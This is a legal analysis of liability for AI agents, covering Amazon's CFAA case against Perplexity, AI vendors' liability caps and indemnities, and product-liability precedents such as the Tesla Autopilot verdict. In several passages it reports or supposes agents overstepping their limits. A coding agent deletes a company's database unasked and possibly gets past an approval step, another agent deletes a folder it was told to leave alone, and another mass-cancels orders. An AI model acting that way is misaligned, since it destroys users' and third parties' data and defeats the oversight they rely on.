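The main obstacle for Perplexity was the Ninth Circuit's own 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Facebook users had voluntarily shared their logins with Power Ventures. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the case means that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have agreed to it, and that a company violates the CFAA if it continues to access the platform after a cease-and-desist letter.

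Like Power Ventures, Perplexity had its users' permission and ignored the platform's refusal. But the judges pointed out that the court in *Power Ventures* had mostly discussed authorisation. It had assumed, without much analysis, that the company itself had accessed Facebook's computers.

They also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 decision in which a trial court held that a browser extension was not accessing Meta's servers when it collected data Meta had already sent to its users. The Assistant does more than collect data, as the Ninth Circuit recognised, but in both cases the user's computer contacted the platform, not the servers of Perplexity or BrandTotal.

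The ruling therefore depends heavily on how Perplexity built its product. Another vendor's product might look the same to Mara but run the browser on the vendor's own servers and log in from there with her password. That would be closer to *Power Ventures*, and the platform's refusal might then override Mara's permission.

A law against breaking into computers can reasonably depend on which computer made the connection, but that is a poor test of who should pay for an agent's mistakes. With either design, the vendor's servers help choose the agent's actions, and the vendor could make the agent ask the user before spending money.

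The judges left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could itself count as accessing a site. Goldman expects courts to examine more closely what vendors do to help their users, and warns that this could lead to inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

### Amazon's next moves

Later in August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The lawsuit continued in the trial court.

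According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that server evidence contradicted. The ruling rests on how Comet communicates with Amazon, so the accusation could be important if the disputed statement was about that.

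The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions the users had agreed to. A platform can block an agent without a court order if it can detect the agent.

### Who pays for harm done during a session

Suppose Mara's agent places and cancels hundreds of orders on Amazon overnight, and Amazon spends thousands of dollars packing goods nobody wants. Amazon would have several reasons to seek compensation from Mara first. It knows who she is, has her card details and a contract with her, and could quote a federal appeals court's opinion that this kind of access is the user's.

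But deciding that Mara entered Amazon's computers does not decide whether she was careless. When a car with defective brakes crashes, the manufacturer may have to pay even though someone else was driving. A court could similarly find that Mara accessed her account and that Perplexity designed the Assistant negligently. The CFAA excludes claims for negligent design of software, so a ruling on what the Act means by "access" can hardly settle such a claim. The judges expressly declined to decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability "in other contexts, including tort claims".

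The ruling was also preliminary. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its two computer-access claims on the evidence so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had met the $5,000 requirement.

| Amazon's possible claim | Most likely defendant | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
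| Unauthorised access under the CFAA | Mara, if anyone | Unlikely to succeed against Perplexity on the evidence so far; claims against users undecided |
| Breach of Amazon's terms | Mara | Still available |
| Negligence | Mara or Perplexity | Undecided |
| Defective product | Perplexity | Undecided |

The contract claim is the greatest risk for Mara. In a footnote, the judges said their ruling did not stop Amazon from controlling access through its terms for users. Those terms have a section on agents that covers software taking even "semi-autonomous action" for someone, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it*. If Mara used an agent that the terms forbid, Amazon would have to prove that the breach caused its loss, but not that she was careless. Proving that is easier for hundreds of cancelled orders than for one ordinary purchase.

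A vendor that defeats a CFAA claim can still lose on contract. The data company hiQ won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn over its collection of public profiles. A trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment to end the case. But hiQ was itself a party to that agreement. Mara accepted Amazon's terms when she opened her account, and Amazon would have to show that they also bound Perplexity.

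Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce seats. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses. The case suggests that a company can be liable for what its customers do with its software if it stays involved enough. Perplexity's servers guide the Assistant through each task, so Amazon could argue that Perplexity is at least as involved.

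### The platform's refusal and the customer's choice

Amazon argues that anyone offering to buy from other businesses on a customer's behalf should do so openly and accept it if a business refuses. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which in its view have the same obligation to restaurants. It also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the service could not see people's passwords or payment methods.

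The strongest part of Amazon's case on losses is its demand that agents identify themselves. A platform that knows it is dealing with an agent can ask for confirmation of a large order, slow down a burst of cancellations, and record whether the customer or the software acted. A vendor that hides its agent prevents the platform from taking these precautions. If the platform would otherwise have prevented the harm, the concealment is a good reason to make the vendor bear more of the loss. It is a weaker reason to make the user bear more, because the user may not know what identifying information the browser sends.

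Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. Techdirt argues that Amazon designs its store to make people buy more than they came for, which doesn't work on an agent that buys only what it was asked to. Amazon told reporters that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages and show people products without considering their shopping history. This may be true, but customers can decide for themselves whether they miss the recommendations.

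The argument for the customer is that they may use their login with whatever software they like. People already let browsers fill in their addresses and card numbers, and Perplexity compared the Assistant to those features. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, says that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes the wider concern that a platform with full control could shut out the journalists and researchers investigating it, whose automated tools rely on access lent by users.

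The comparison with filling in an address is weaker for an agent that chooses the product and completes the purchase. The more the software decides, the less its actions show about what the customer wanted. A customer's right to choose a tool also does not justify hiding the tool from the shop. But a platform can use the same disclosure to exclude a competitor as to prevent mistakes. Goldman sees a similar problem with legal control over access, because website operators need it to fend off attacks but will claim more of it than they should.

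### Should a platform that must admit agents pay for their mistakes?

The law could require agents to identify themselves and require platforms to have a good reason for excluding them. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* reports that Senator Mark Warner has introduced the AI AGENT Act of 2026, which would create a federal framework for consumer agents. The bill's full name includes the words "Access", "Gatekeeper" and "Nondiscriminatory", but it is unclear how far the bill would go.

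If the law stopped a platform from refusing risky agents, the platform could fairly ask to pay less for the harm they cause, because it would have lost a way to prevent that harm. The platform also did not choose the agent, has no control over its training and may have no contract with its vendor. If it had to compensate everyone harmed by agents it could not refuse, its other customers would probably pay higher prices.

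That argument applies only to harm the platform could have prevented by refusing entry. A platform required to admit agents would still decide what an account can do after login. Railway could have delayed deletions, and the gym's booking company could have checked who was cancelling a reservation. A duty to admit agents would not have made either precaution harder, so it should not excuse a platform for skipping such precautions.

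A duty to admit agents could even raise the platform's standard of care, because the platform would know that agents will come and that some will make mistakes. IMDA's group left open whether online services should guard against agents specifically, but a platform with thousands of agents among its customers would struggle to argue that it need not. A higher standard is fair only if the platform can tell which visitors are agents and can suspend one that keeps causing damage.

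A platform that could refuse agents but admits them has a weaker claim to pay less of the loss, particularly if it earns money from their purchases. The claim is stronger if the platform openly bans an agent, at least against people who knew about the ban. A Muse user who sees Amazon's warning and gets around it has chosen to take a risk with Amazon's property, which could justify making the user pay for damage to Amazon. It would not justify leaving uncompensated another customer whom the agent's mistake also harmed, since Amazon's ban did nothing to warn or protect that customer.

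## What the contracts of AI companies say

Amazon can bring a contract claim against Mara because she accepted its terms when she opened her account. When she subscribed to her AI agent, she accepted another contract, which controls most of what she can recover from the agent's vendor. The largest AI companies have separate contracts for consumers and businesses. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to the Free, Pro and Max plans for its assistant, Claude. Its commercial terms cover team and enterprise plans, and customers who build software on its models. The user's plan determines which contract covers its coding agent, Claude Code, so two people who lose files because of the agent may have different rights.

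### Who answers for the agent's actions

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October 2025, use the word "Actions" for what Claude does on a user's behalf, such as operating software or processing data. The user is responsible for all Actions. The user also accepts that Actions may contain errors or have unintended results, and that the user should not rely on them without independently checking them. This is sensible advice for written answers, which a user can check before acting on them, but it is less useful for actions such as deletions, which have usually happened by the time anyone can check them.

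ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms, captured a newer copy of Anthropic's consumer terms on 21 October 2026. The wording may not have changed, because ConductAtlas also logged a new version of OpenAI's business terms when OpenAI only shortened the header.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, deal with agents in more detail. The user decides what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and is responsible for what it does with them. The user must also oversee the agent in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, including by setting limits and reviewing what it does. These terms apply to both consumers and businesses, and override the main contract if the two conflict.

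IMDA's group doubted that Alice should have to monitor her agent while it booked a class. OpenAI's clause may not require her to either, since booking a class needs less oversight than running a payroll. But OpenAI could cite the clause against the user in almost any case where the user was asleep while the agent acted.

Cursor's *Terms of Service* make users bear all the risks of using "suggestions", Cursor's word for the code and other output its software produces. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Cursor added this term in June 2025. Under a separate clause, users who let Cursor run code without asking them first assume all the risks of that code, including outages and data loss, and are solely responsible for safeguards, testing and monitoring.

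A user could argue that some of what an agent does falls outside such clauses. Anthropic defines Actions as things Claude does on the user's behalf and based on the user's inputs. It is debatable whether deleting a folder that the user said to leave alone meets either condition. Courts often interpret an unclear standard term against the company that wrote it. But winning this argument against Anthropic would help the user little, because the company's limits on damages cover anything related to the service, whether or not it counts as an Action.

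### A $50,000 loss and a $120 cap

Suppose Mara pays Anthropic $20 a month for an agent, and the agent destroys scans worth $50,000. Anthropic's consumer terms exclude all damages, including direct ones, as far as the law allows. If a court enforces that exclusion, Mara recovers nothing from Anthropic.

If the court does not enforce it, the next paragraph caps what Anthropic owes her at $100 or what she paid in the six months before the loss, whichever is greater. At $20 a month, her cap is $120, or 0.24% of her $50,000 loss. The cap applies to all her claims together, so a second accident would not entitle her to another $120.

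Other companies' caps are similar. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cap its liability to American consumers at $100 or twelve months' fees, whichever is greater. Loyal Agents, a project that surveyed AI companies' terms in April 2026, recorded a slightly higher minimum for Google's cap.

| Contract | Effective date | Cap on the company's liability | Cap at $20 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | 8 October 2025 | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $120 |
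| OpenAI, consumer, United States | 1 January 2026 | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $240 |
| Google, consumer | 22 May 2024 | Twelve months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | $240 |
| Cursor, standard terms | 13 August 2026 (a later version is dated 3 September) | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $120 |
| Anthropic, business | 17 June 2025 | Twelve months' fees | $240 |
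| OpenAI, business | May 2025 (revised 1 January 2026) | Twelve months' fees, with exceptions | $240 |

A liability cap based on fees limits the customer to roughly a refund, like the one Replit promised Lemkin. A refund is adequate when software fails to work, but not when it deletes something valuable.

Collecting even this much may be difficult. OpenAI sends most disputes with American consumers to individual arbitration, a private process without a judge or jury, unless the customer opts out within 30 days of opening an account. It also allows individual claims in small-claims courts, which suit a claim for $240. Cursor used arbitration too until 13 August 2026. Since then it has required lawsuits in the courts of two Texas counties, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* (2026), and few customers elsewhere would sue there for $120.

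### What businesses get that consumers do not

Business customers get better terms, though usually not a much higher cap. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit both sides' liability to twelve months' fees and exclude indirect losses, with lost profits and lost data among the examples. It is unclear whether this excludes lost data in every case or only when the loss is indirect. A customer whose database was wiped by an agent would have good reason to argue that only indirect losses are excluded, because the loss of the database is very direct.

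OpenAI accepted somewhat more liability in the business agreement it published in May 2025. It promised that its services would work as documented in all material respects. If OpenAI broke its security commitments, the customer could also claim for indirect losses, but only up to the cap. The cap did not apply to gross negligence (extreme carelessness) or wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas found that the agreement still contained this exception in 2026. OpenAI's consumer terms have no such exception.

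Cursor's *Master Services Agreement*, its contract for business customers, also promises that the product will perform substantially as documented. (By early December 2026 the page carried the notice "Cursor is now Grok Build", but the contract still named Anysphere as the supplier.) If the documentation describes a guardrail that stops an agent from altering live systems, and the guardrail fails, the customer can claim breach of contract without having to prove that Cursor was careless. Customers on the standard terms get the software "as is".

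All of these companies offer customers less protection for betas, the trial versions of new features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability to business customers for a beta to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. Cursor accepts no liability for betas. Customers therefore have the weakest claims over the least tested features, although the companies have good reason to warn them, as these contracts do, that a trial version may fail.

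### The user's promise to pay the company's claims

An indemnity in Anthropic's consumer terms could cost a user far more than the cap. It requires the user to cover, without an upper limit, Anthropic's losses and legal fees from claims related to their use of Claude or its Actions.

Suppose Alice's agent is Claude on a consumer plan, and the victims of the identity theft sue Anthropic and win $200,000. Under the indemnity, Anthropic could ask Alice for the $200,000 and its legal fees. If the victims sued Alice instead and won the same amount, she could recover at most $120 from Anthropic, assuming she pays $20 a month. Under the contract, she bears nearly the whole loss either way. But Anthropic might never pursue an ordinary customer, who probably could not pay and whose case would attract bad publicity.

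The other companies ask for less. OpenAI's US terms require an indemnity only from businesses and organisations. Cursor's standard terms require one from all users, but mainly for misuse of the product, breaches of the terms or the law, and inputs that violate someone else's rights. A user whose agent accidentally deleted files has not clearly done any of these.

Anthropic's business customers must cover claims about their inputs and about prohibited uses, which is a narrower obligation than its consumers have. Anthropic covers claims that a customer's paid use of its services infringed someone's intellectual property. It makes no similar promise about an agent that deletes a stranger's files or cancels a stranger's booking.

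### Does the vendor agree to act for the user?

Agency law could help Mara recover from her vendor if the vendor were her legal agent, which requires the vendor's consent. Loyal Agents examined AI companies' contracts for evidence of that consent. The project is not neutral, because it wants these companies to accept duties such as loyalty, obedience and confidentiality, but it published dated copies of the terms so that others could check its work.

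Its survey covered four consumer products: Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The researchers checked whether each contract expressly denied that the company was the user's agent, committed the company to defined duties to the user, put the risk on the user without discussing such duties, or did none of these. All four put the risk on the user without discussing such duties. Paying for a better plan made no material difference.

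Express denials of an agency relationship appeared in the business contracts. OpenAI's states that OpenAI and the customer "are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors". xAI has a similar clause for its enterprise customers. Loyal Agents corrected its report on this point because the clause it had found was in OpenAI's business agreement, not the consumer terms.

The survey is small and covers only companies that sell general assistants, so it does not show what specialised agent vendors such as Cursor promise. It also predates OpenAI's November update, but that update puts still more responsibility on users, which fits the survey's finding.

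These clauses probably matter less than they appear to, because American courts decide whether an agency relationship exists from how the parties deal with each other, and the label in their contract does not settle the question. A clause denying agency is still evidence that the vendor never agreed to act for the customer. Anthropic's consumer terms contain no such clause, so Mara can argue that Anthropic did agree, though silence is weak evidence of consent.

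The clause making users responsible for every Action is also consistent with an agency relationship, since principals have similar responsibilities. But a principal could claim against a legal agent who exceeded their authority, whereas the AI companies' terms leave users little or nothing to claim when an AI agent exceeds its authority.

### Taking an agent onto somebody else's platform

The Ninth Circuit left platforms free to control access through their terms, and AI companies do so for their own services. Anthropic sells agents that work inside other companies' websites, but its consumer terms forbid access to its own services "through automated or non-human means" without an API key or its permission. Someone who wanted OpenClaw to use an ordinary Claude subscription would therefore need Anthropic's permission, just as Amazon says Perplexity needs Amazon's. OpenAI and xAI also blocked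 bots from their websites, so the software used for Loyal Agents took copies of their terms from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

Anthropic's terms also require users to promise that they have every permission needed for Claude to connect to other services and act on them. If a shop's terms ban outside agents, a user who sends Claude there breaks the contract with the shop and probably the promise to Anthropic. If the shop sued Anthropic instead of the user, Anthropic could invoke the user's indemnity.

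OpenAI takes much the same position. Users must have permission to use any account or payment method they give an agent. They are also supposed to read a service's terms and privacy policy before enabling an app that connects ChatGPT to it. This makes each customer responsible for comparing two long contracts. For the most popular sites, a vendor could do this with far less work by having a lawyer read each site's terms once and building a warning into the product. A vendor that knows a platform has banned its agent, as Perplexity did, has even less excuse for not telling customers.

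Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers to share their login details with anyone else. If an AI agent is only a tool, a user who types a password into an agent running on their own computer has not shared it with anyone. That is harder to argue when the agent stores the password on its vendor's servers. Whether a user has broken the contract could therefore depend on the design of the software, which was also important in Amazon's case against Perplexity.

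### PocketOS's loss, contract by contract

PocketOS's most obvious contract claim over the agent was against Cursor. If Cursor's terms in April 2026 contained the same clauses as the August version, the outcome would depend largely on whether PocketOS had allowed the agent to run commands without approval. If it had, it expressly accepted the risk of data loss under one of those clauses. If it had not, and the agent got past the approval step, that clause would not apply, and Cursor would have to rely on the general clause about the risks of suggestions.

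If PocketOS was on the standard terms, the cap would apply in either case. A company paying $200 a month could recover at most $1,200 for three months of missing records and a weekend of emergency work. A customer on the business agreement could also rely on Cursor's promise that the product would perform as documented. Crane's complaint that the advertised guardrails failed fits that promise well, but the same agreement makes the customer responsible for whatever happens when the agent runs code unattended. A court would have to decide which clause prevails.

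Cursor buys models from Anthropic, presumably on Anthropic's commercial terms or a negotiated version of them. If PocketOS won against Cursor, Cursor might want Anthropic to share the cost. Anthropic's indemnity would not help, since it covers only intellectual property. Anthropic's liability cap of twelve months' fees might not be much of an obstacle, because Cursor's fees are probably very large. But Cursor would struggle to find a promise that Anthropic had broken, because Anthropic supplies its models "as is" and makes customers responsible for deciding where a human should review the output. Cursor would also have little loss to pass on if its own cap had reduced PocketOS's claim to $1,200.

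PocketOS did not need a contract with Anthropic to use Claude through Cursor, so it might have none. That would make a negligence claim harder in one respect, because PocketOS would have to show that Anthropic owed it a duty of care. But Anthropic's own liability cap would not apply, because it binds only Anthropic's customers. The cap in Cursor's standard terms protects Anysphere and people connected with it, such as its affiliates and employees, and does not mention the companies that supply its models. Those companies disclaim all warranties in a clause of the business agreement, but disclaiming a warranty is not the same as limiting liability for carelessness. PocketOS might therefore have an uncapped claim against Anthropic, though it would be difficult to win.

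The hosting agreement between PocketOS and Railway is another separate contract, so Cursor's terms could not reduce what Railway owed for immediately deleting the volume, and any limits in Railway's terms would not protect Cursor.

The car rental businesses' contracts with PocketOS would govern any claim they made against it. Unless those contracts also capped liability, PocketOS could owe its customers the full cost of their lost bookings while recovering no more than $1,200 from Cursor. Other small companies that build their services with AI agents face the same risk. Their simplest protection is to cap liability in their customer contracts, but that would pass the loss on again, to businesses that know even less about the agent.

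### What can defeat the terms

All the disclaimers apply only as far as the law permits. In the United States, a court can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. Anthropic and OpenAI choose California law for their American customers, and California courts look for unfairness both in how the contract was made and in its terms. A lot of one kind of unfairness can make up for having only a little of the other.

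The way people accept these contracts is easy to criticize, since nobody can negotiate the terms when signing up. Anthropic has tried to avoid the charge of hiding its limits on liability by printing them in capitals and explaining that it did so to make sure people see them. The terms themselves are harder to challenge, because American courts regularly enforce liability caps in standard contracts, especially for cheap services. Excluding all damages looks less fair, but if a court struck out that sentence, Anthropic would still have the cap. The consumer indemnity may be the clause most open to challenge, because it has no limit and no exception for harm that was Anthropic's fault.

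Gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, can also defeat a cap on liability. California does not let companies contract out of liability for fraud or deliberate injury, and its courts generally refuse to enforce a release from gross negligence. Appeals courts applying Texas law, which now governs Cursor's standard terms, have disagreed about whether such releases are enforceable. The exception matters mainly when losses are large, as in the dispute over the security company CrowdStrike's cap.

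Gross negligence is hard to prove, because a customer would have to show much more than a model doing something unexpected. The best evidence would be that a vendor knew a safeguard had failed and kept advertising it without a fix or a warning. Crane's report of the bug that a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025 is a possible starting point, but a claimant would also need to know what Cursor did about the bug afterwards, and that information is in Cursor's own records.

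European consumers have stronger rights. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI promises to use reasonable skill and care and sets no fixed cap on its liability. It accepts responsibility for losses that it causes by breaking the terms or that were reasonably foreseeable when the customer agreed to them. Customers can sue in their local courts under their local law. Anthropic also has a separate European version of its consumer terms, under which customers contract with its Irish company.

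OpenAI's terms are probably more generous to Europeans because of the law there. Under a 1993 EU directive, a term that a consumer could not negotiate does not bind them if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to their disadvantage. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 contains a similar test, and it also stops traders from excluding their duty to provide services with reasonable care and skill. EU product liability law bars companies from contracting out of the liability it imposes. These rules could also limit OpenAI's clause on agents. It can be fair to hold a consumer responsible for choosing what an agent may do, but a clause that made the consumer pay for OpenAI's own carelessness would be much harder to justify.

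This protection ends when the customer uses the product for business. OpenAI's European terms then apply the American cap of $100 or twelve months' fees, along with California law and the courts of San Francisco. These terms would probably apply to Mara if she lived in Dublin, because she runs a picture archive. A neighbour who lost family photographs in the same way would face no fixed cap. English law requires exclusions in a company's standard business terms to be reasonable, but the choice of California law makes it harder for a small British business to rely on that rule.

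A contract's disclaimers do not bind people who are not party to it, so neither Anthropic nor Cursor could use its liability cap against the historian or the gym member. Outsiders also cannot rely on a company's promises to its customers, and OpenAI stated in its 2025 business agreement that the agreement gives them no rights.

### Low prices and unseen uses

Both Anthropic and Cursor state in their terms that they would not offer the service without these limits. The case for a very low cap depends heavily on how often agents cause large losses. If one in 10,000 subscribers lost $50,000 each month and the vendor had to pay, compensation would cost $5 per subscriber, a quarter of a $20 monthly subscription. If the rate were one in a million, it would cost five cents. Companies can estimate the rate much better than any one user can, because they can see complaints from all their customers.

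The companies' better argument is that they cannot see how much a customer stands to lose. An agent clearing out a folder might be deleting one customer's old drafts or the only copies of Mara's scans, and both customers pay the same $20. If the company had to compensate everyone in full, people with worthless files would be paying to insure people with valuable ones. Mara knows what her scans are worth and can copy them to another drive, and a cap on the company's liability gives her a reason to do so.

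That argument justifies leaving users with some of the risk, particularly for data they could have backed up. It is less persuasive for risks that depend on the vendor's design. Users cannot negotiate the terms, and the main products have such similar liability caps that shopping around gains them little. They also have no practical way to inspect what they are buying. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all prohibit reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works). Cursor also forbids customers to probe its service, or to share benchmark results without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The benchmark condition is reasonable because it discourages misleading comparisons. But a company that restricts inspection has a weaker case that its customers knowingly accepted the risk.

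The terms can also change after a customer has come to depend on the product. Cursor's changes take effect as soon as it posts them. It asks users to check the page periodically and treats continued use of the service as acceptance. OpenAI gives consumers at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm their position.

A cap also applies equally to a vendor that tested its approval step thoroughly and one that knew the step was broken, unless the customer can prove gross negligence. Vendors have other reasons to be careful, including their reputations. Railway and Replit both changed their products within days of a public complaint, without a court order. But reputation works best as an incentive when the customer has an audience, as Crane and Lemkin did, and Mara's lost scans would probably not reach the news.

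The companies have accepted an uncertain risk when customers wanted them to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all promise to defend business customers against some intellectual property claims, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI applies its usual liability cap to that promise. OpenAI withholds part of its protection from customers who turned off or ignored its safety features. A vendor could offer similar cover for agents by agreeing to pay more than a refund if its agent bypassed an approval step that the customer had left on.

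Intellectual property claims are easier for a vendor to cover than deletions, because many concern training data that the vendor chose, while the damage from a deletion depends on the customer's files. But the approval step that fails is also the vendor's own work, and a cap of a few thousand dollars per customer would keep the cost predictable. Loyal Agents points out that a company selling an agent can accept defined duties to its customers even if the company that supplies the model does not.

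## Software liability in American courts: Tesla, CrowdStrike and Character.AI

A liability cap in a vendor's contract does not bind people outside that contract, and agency law makes a vendor liable only if it agreed to act for somebody. Product liability requires neither a contract nor such an agreement. In most American states, a company that sells a defective product must pay for injuries the defect causes, even if it was careful and the injured person bought nothing from it.

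AI companies' two main defences are that software may not count as a product and that people who have lost only money usually cannot sue in tort. As of late 2026, no American court appears to have decided who pays when an AI agent misuses access its user gave it. Amazon's case against Perplexity was about entering a website, not damage done there. The nearest rulings concern Tesla's driver assistance, Character.AI's chatbots and CrowdStrike's security program.

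### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's design, like a car that leaves the factory with a loose brake cable. It has a design defect if the design itself is unreasonably dangerous, so that every unit shares the problem. It has a warning defect if the seller fails to disclose a danger that users would not notice.

| Defect | What PocketOS might argue about its coding agent |
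|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Very little, because every customer gets the same software |
| Design | Cursor should have made the agent ask before deleting anything on an outside service |
| Warning | Cursor or Anthropic should have told users plainly that the agent may use credentials it finds |

Florida courts use two tests for a design defect, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could foresee. Advertising affects what consumers expect, so Cursor's documentation, which Crane says described guardrails, would help PocketOS under this test.

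Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. PocketOS could point to OpenHands, the coding agent that asks before it continues and overstepped less often in Qu and colleagues' tests. In a claim against Railway, it could point to the delay that Railway's dashboard already applied to deletions.

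Neither test requires the safest possible design. The risk-utility test is also close to a test for carelessness, although it applies to the product and not to the maker's conduct. Strict product liability is therefore less strict than it sounds. The claimant need not prove carelessness but must still prove a defect, which in a design case requires an expert witness.

### How a jury divided the blame for a Tesla crash

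On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout. It would have kept the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo suffered serious injuries.

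McGee admitted that he had not been looking and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for not paying attention. He often got around this by pulling over, putting the car in park and starting again.

There was also evidence against Tesla. The company had recorded McGee's misuse but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers use it on two-lane county roads like this one. The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car sounded no alarm and did not brake.

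Earlier Autopilot lawsuits had involved injured drivers. Benavides and Angulo were the first third-party victims, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla argued that the driver was the only cause of the crash. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom rejected this argument because an injury can have several legal causes, and the claimants' experts had given evidence that Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to stop paying attention. She dismissed the manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation claims but sent the design and warning claims to a jury. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that the warning claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

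In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% under comparative fault, in which a jury assigns each responsible party a percentage. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which cover only Tesla's share. The total award against Tesla was $242.57 million, made up of $42.57 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. Dividing the compensatory amount by 0.33 gives a full loss of $129 million.

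| | Full loss | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59 million | $39.53 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $46.9 million | $23.1 million |
| Compensatory damages | $129 million | $86.43 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | | | $200 million |
| Total Tesla must pay | | | $242.57 million |

In Florida, each party generally pays only its own share of compensatory damages. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the claimants, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Few drivers could pay $86 million, so the victims probably bear much of McGee's share. The same could happen to a stranger harmed by an AI agent if a jury put most of the blame on the user. Tesla's punitive damages were not reduced by the jury's percentages, because they punish Tesla for its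 own conduct.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In an earlier motion to Bloom, Tesla (2025) argued that Florida law allowed no punitive damages in this case, or at most three times its compensatory share of $42.57 million. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or impose the limit, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

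Four business groups also support Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that the jury faulted the car for lacking three features that were not standard in 2019: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. They add that such braking can be triggered by hazards that do not exist and cause a rear-end collision. Their argument is good for the braking but not for the road restriction, because the claimants' experts testified that Cadillac's Super Cruise already had one by 2019, and federal crash investigators had recommended such limits in 2017.

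The Tesla case is a useful guide to dividing fault between a user and a software vendor. Like Tesla, agent vendors tell users to supervise products that make it easy not to. McGee restarting Autopilot after each lockout resembles a user who approves every prompt without reading it. If the verdict stands, a vendor that knows its customers do this will find it harder to blame them for the whole loss, regardless of the instructions in its manual or terms.

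But Autopilot failed to rescue McGee from his own mistake, whereas the PocketOS agent deleted a database without being asked, which is a reason to give its suppliers a larger share of the loss than Tesla's. Tesla also made both the car and its software, so the jury did not have to divide fault between a vendor and a model provider. The biggest difference is the type of harm. A car is plainly a product, and the victims were killed or injured, so Tesla could use neither of the software industry's main defences.

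### Character.AI and the meaning of "product"

American product liability law developed around physical things. An influential summary by the American Law Institute gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products. A later version defines a product as tangible personal property, but adds that other things, such as electricity, can count if they are distributed and used similarly. Haykel writes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) that American courts have typically treated standalone software as a service, which falls outside these rules.

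In May 2025, a federal court in Florida took a different view of Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old user, died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, claiming among other things that the app was defective.

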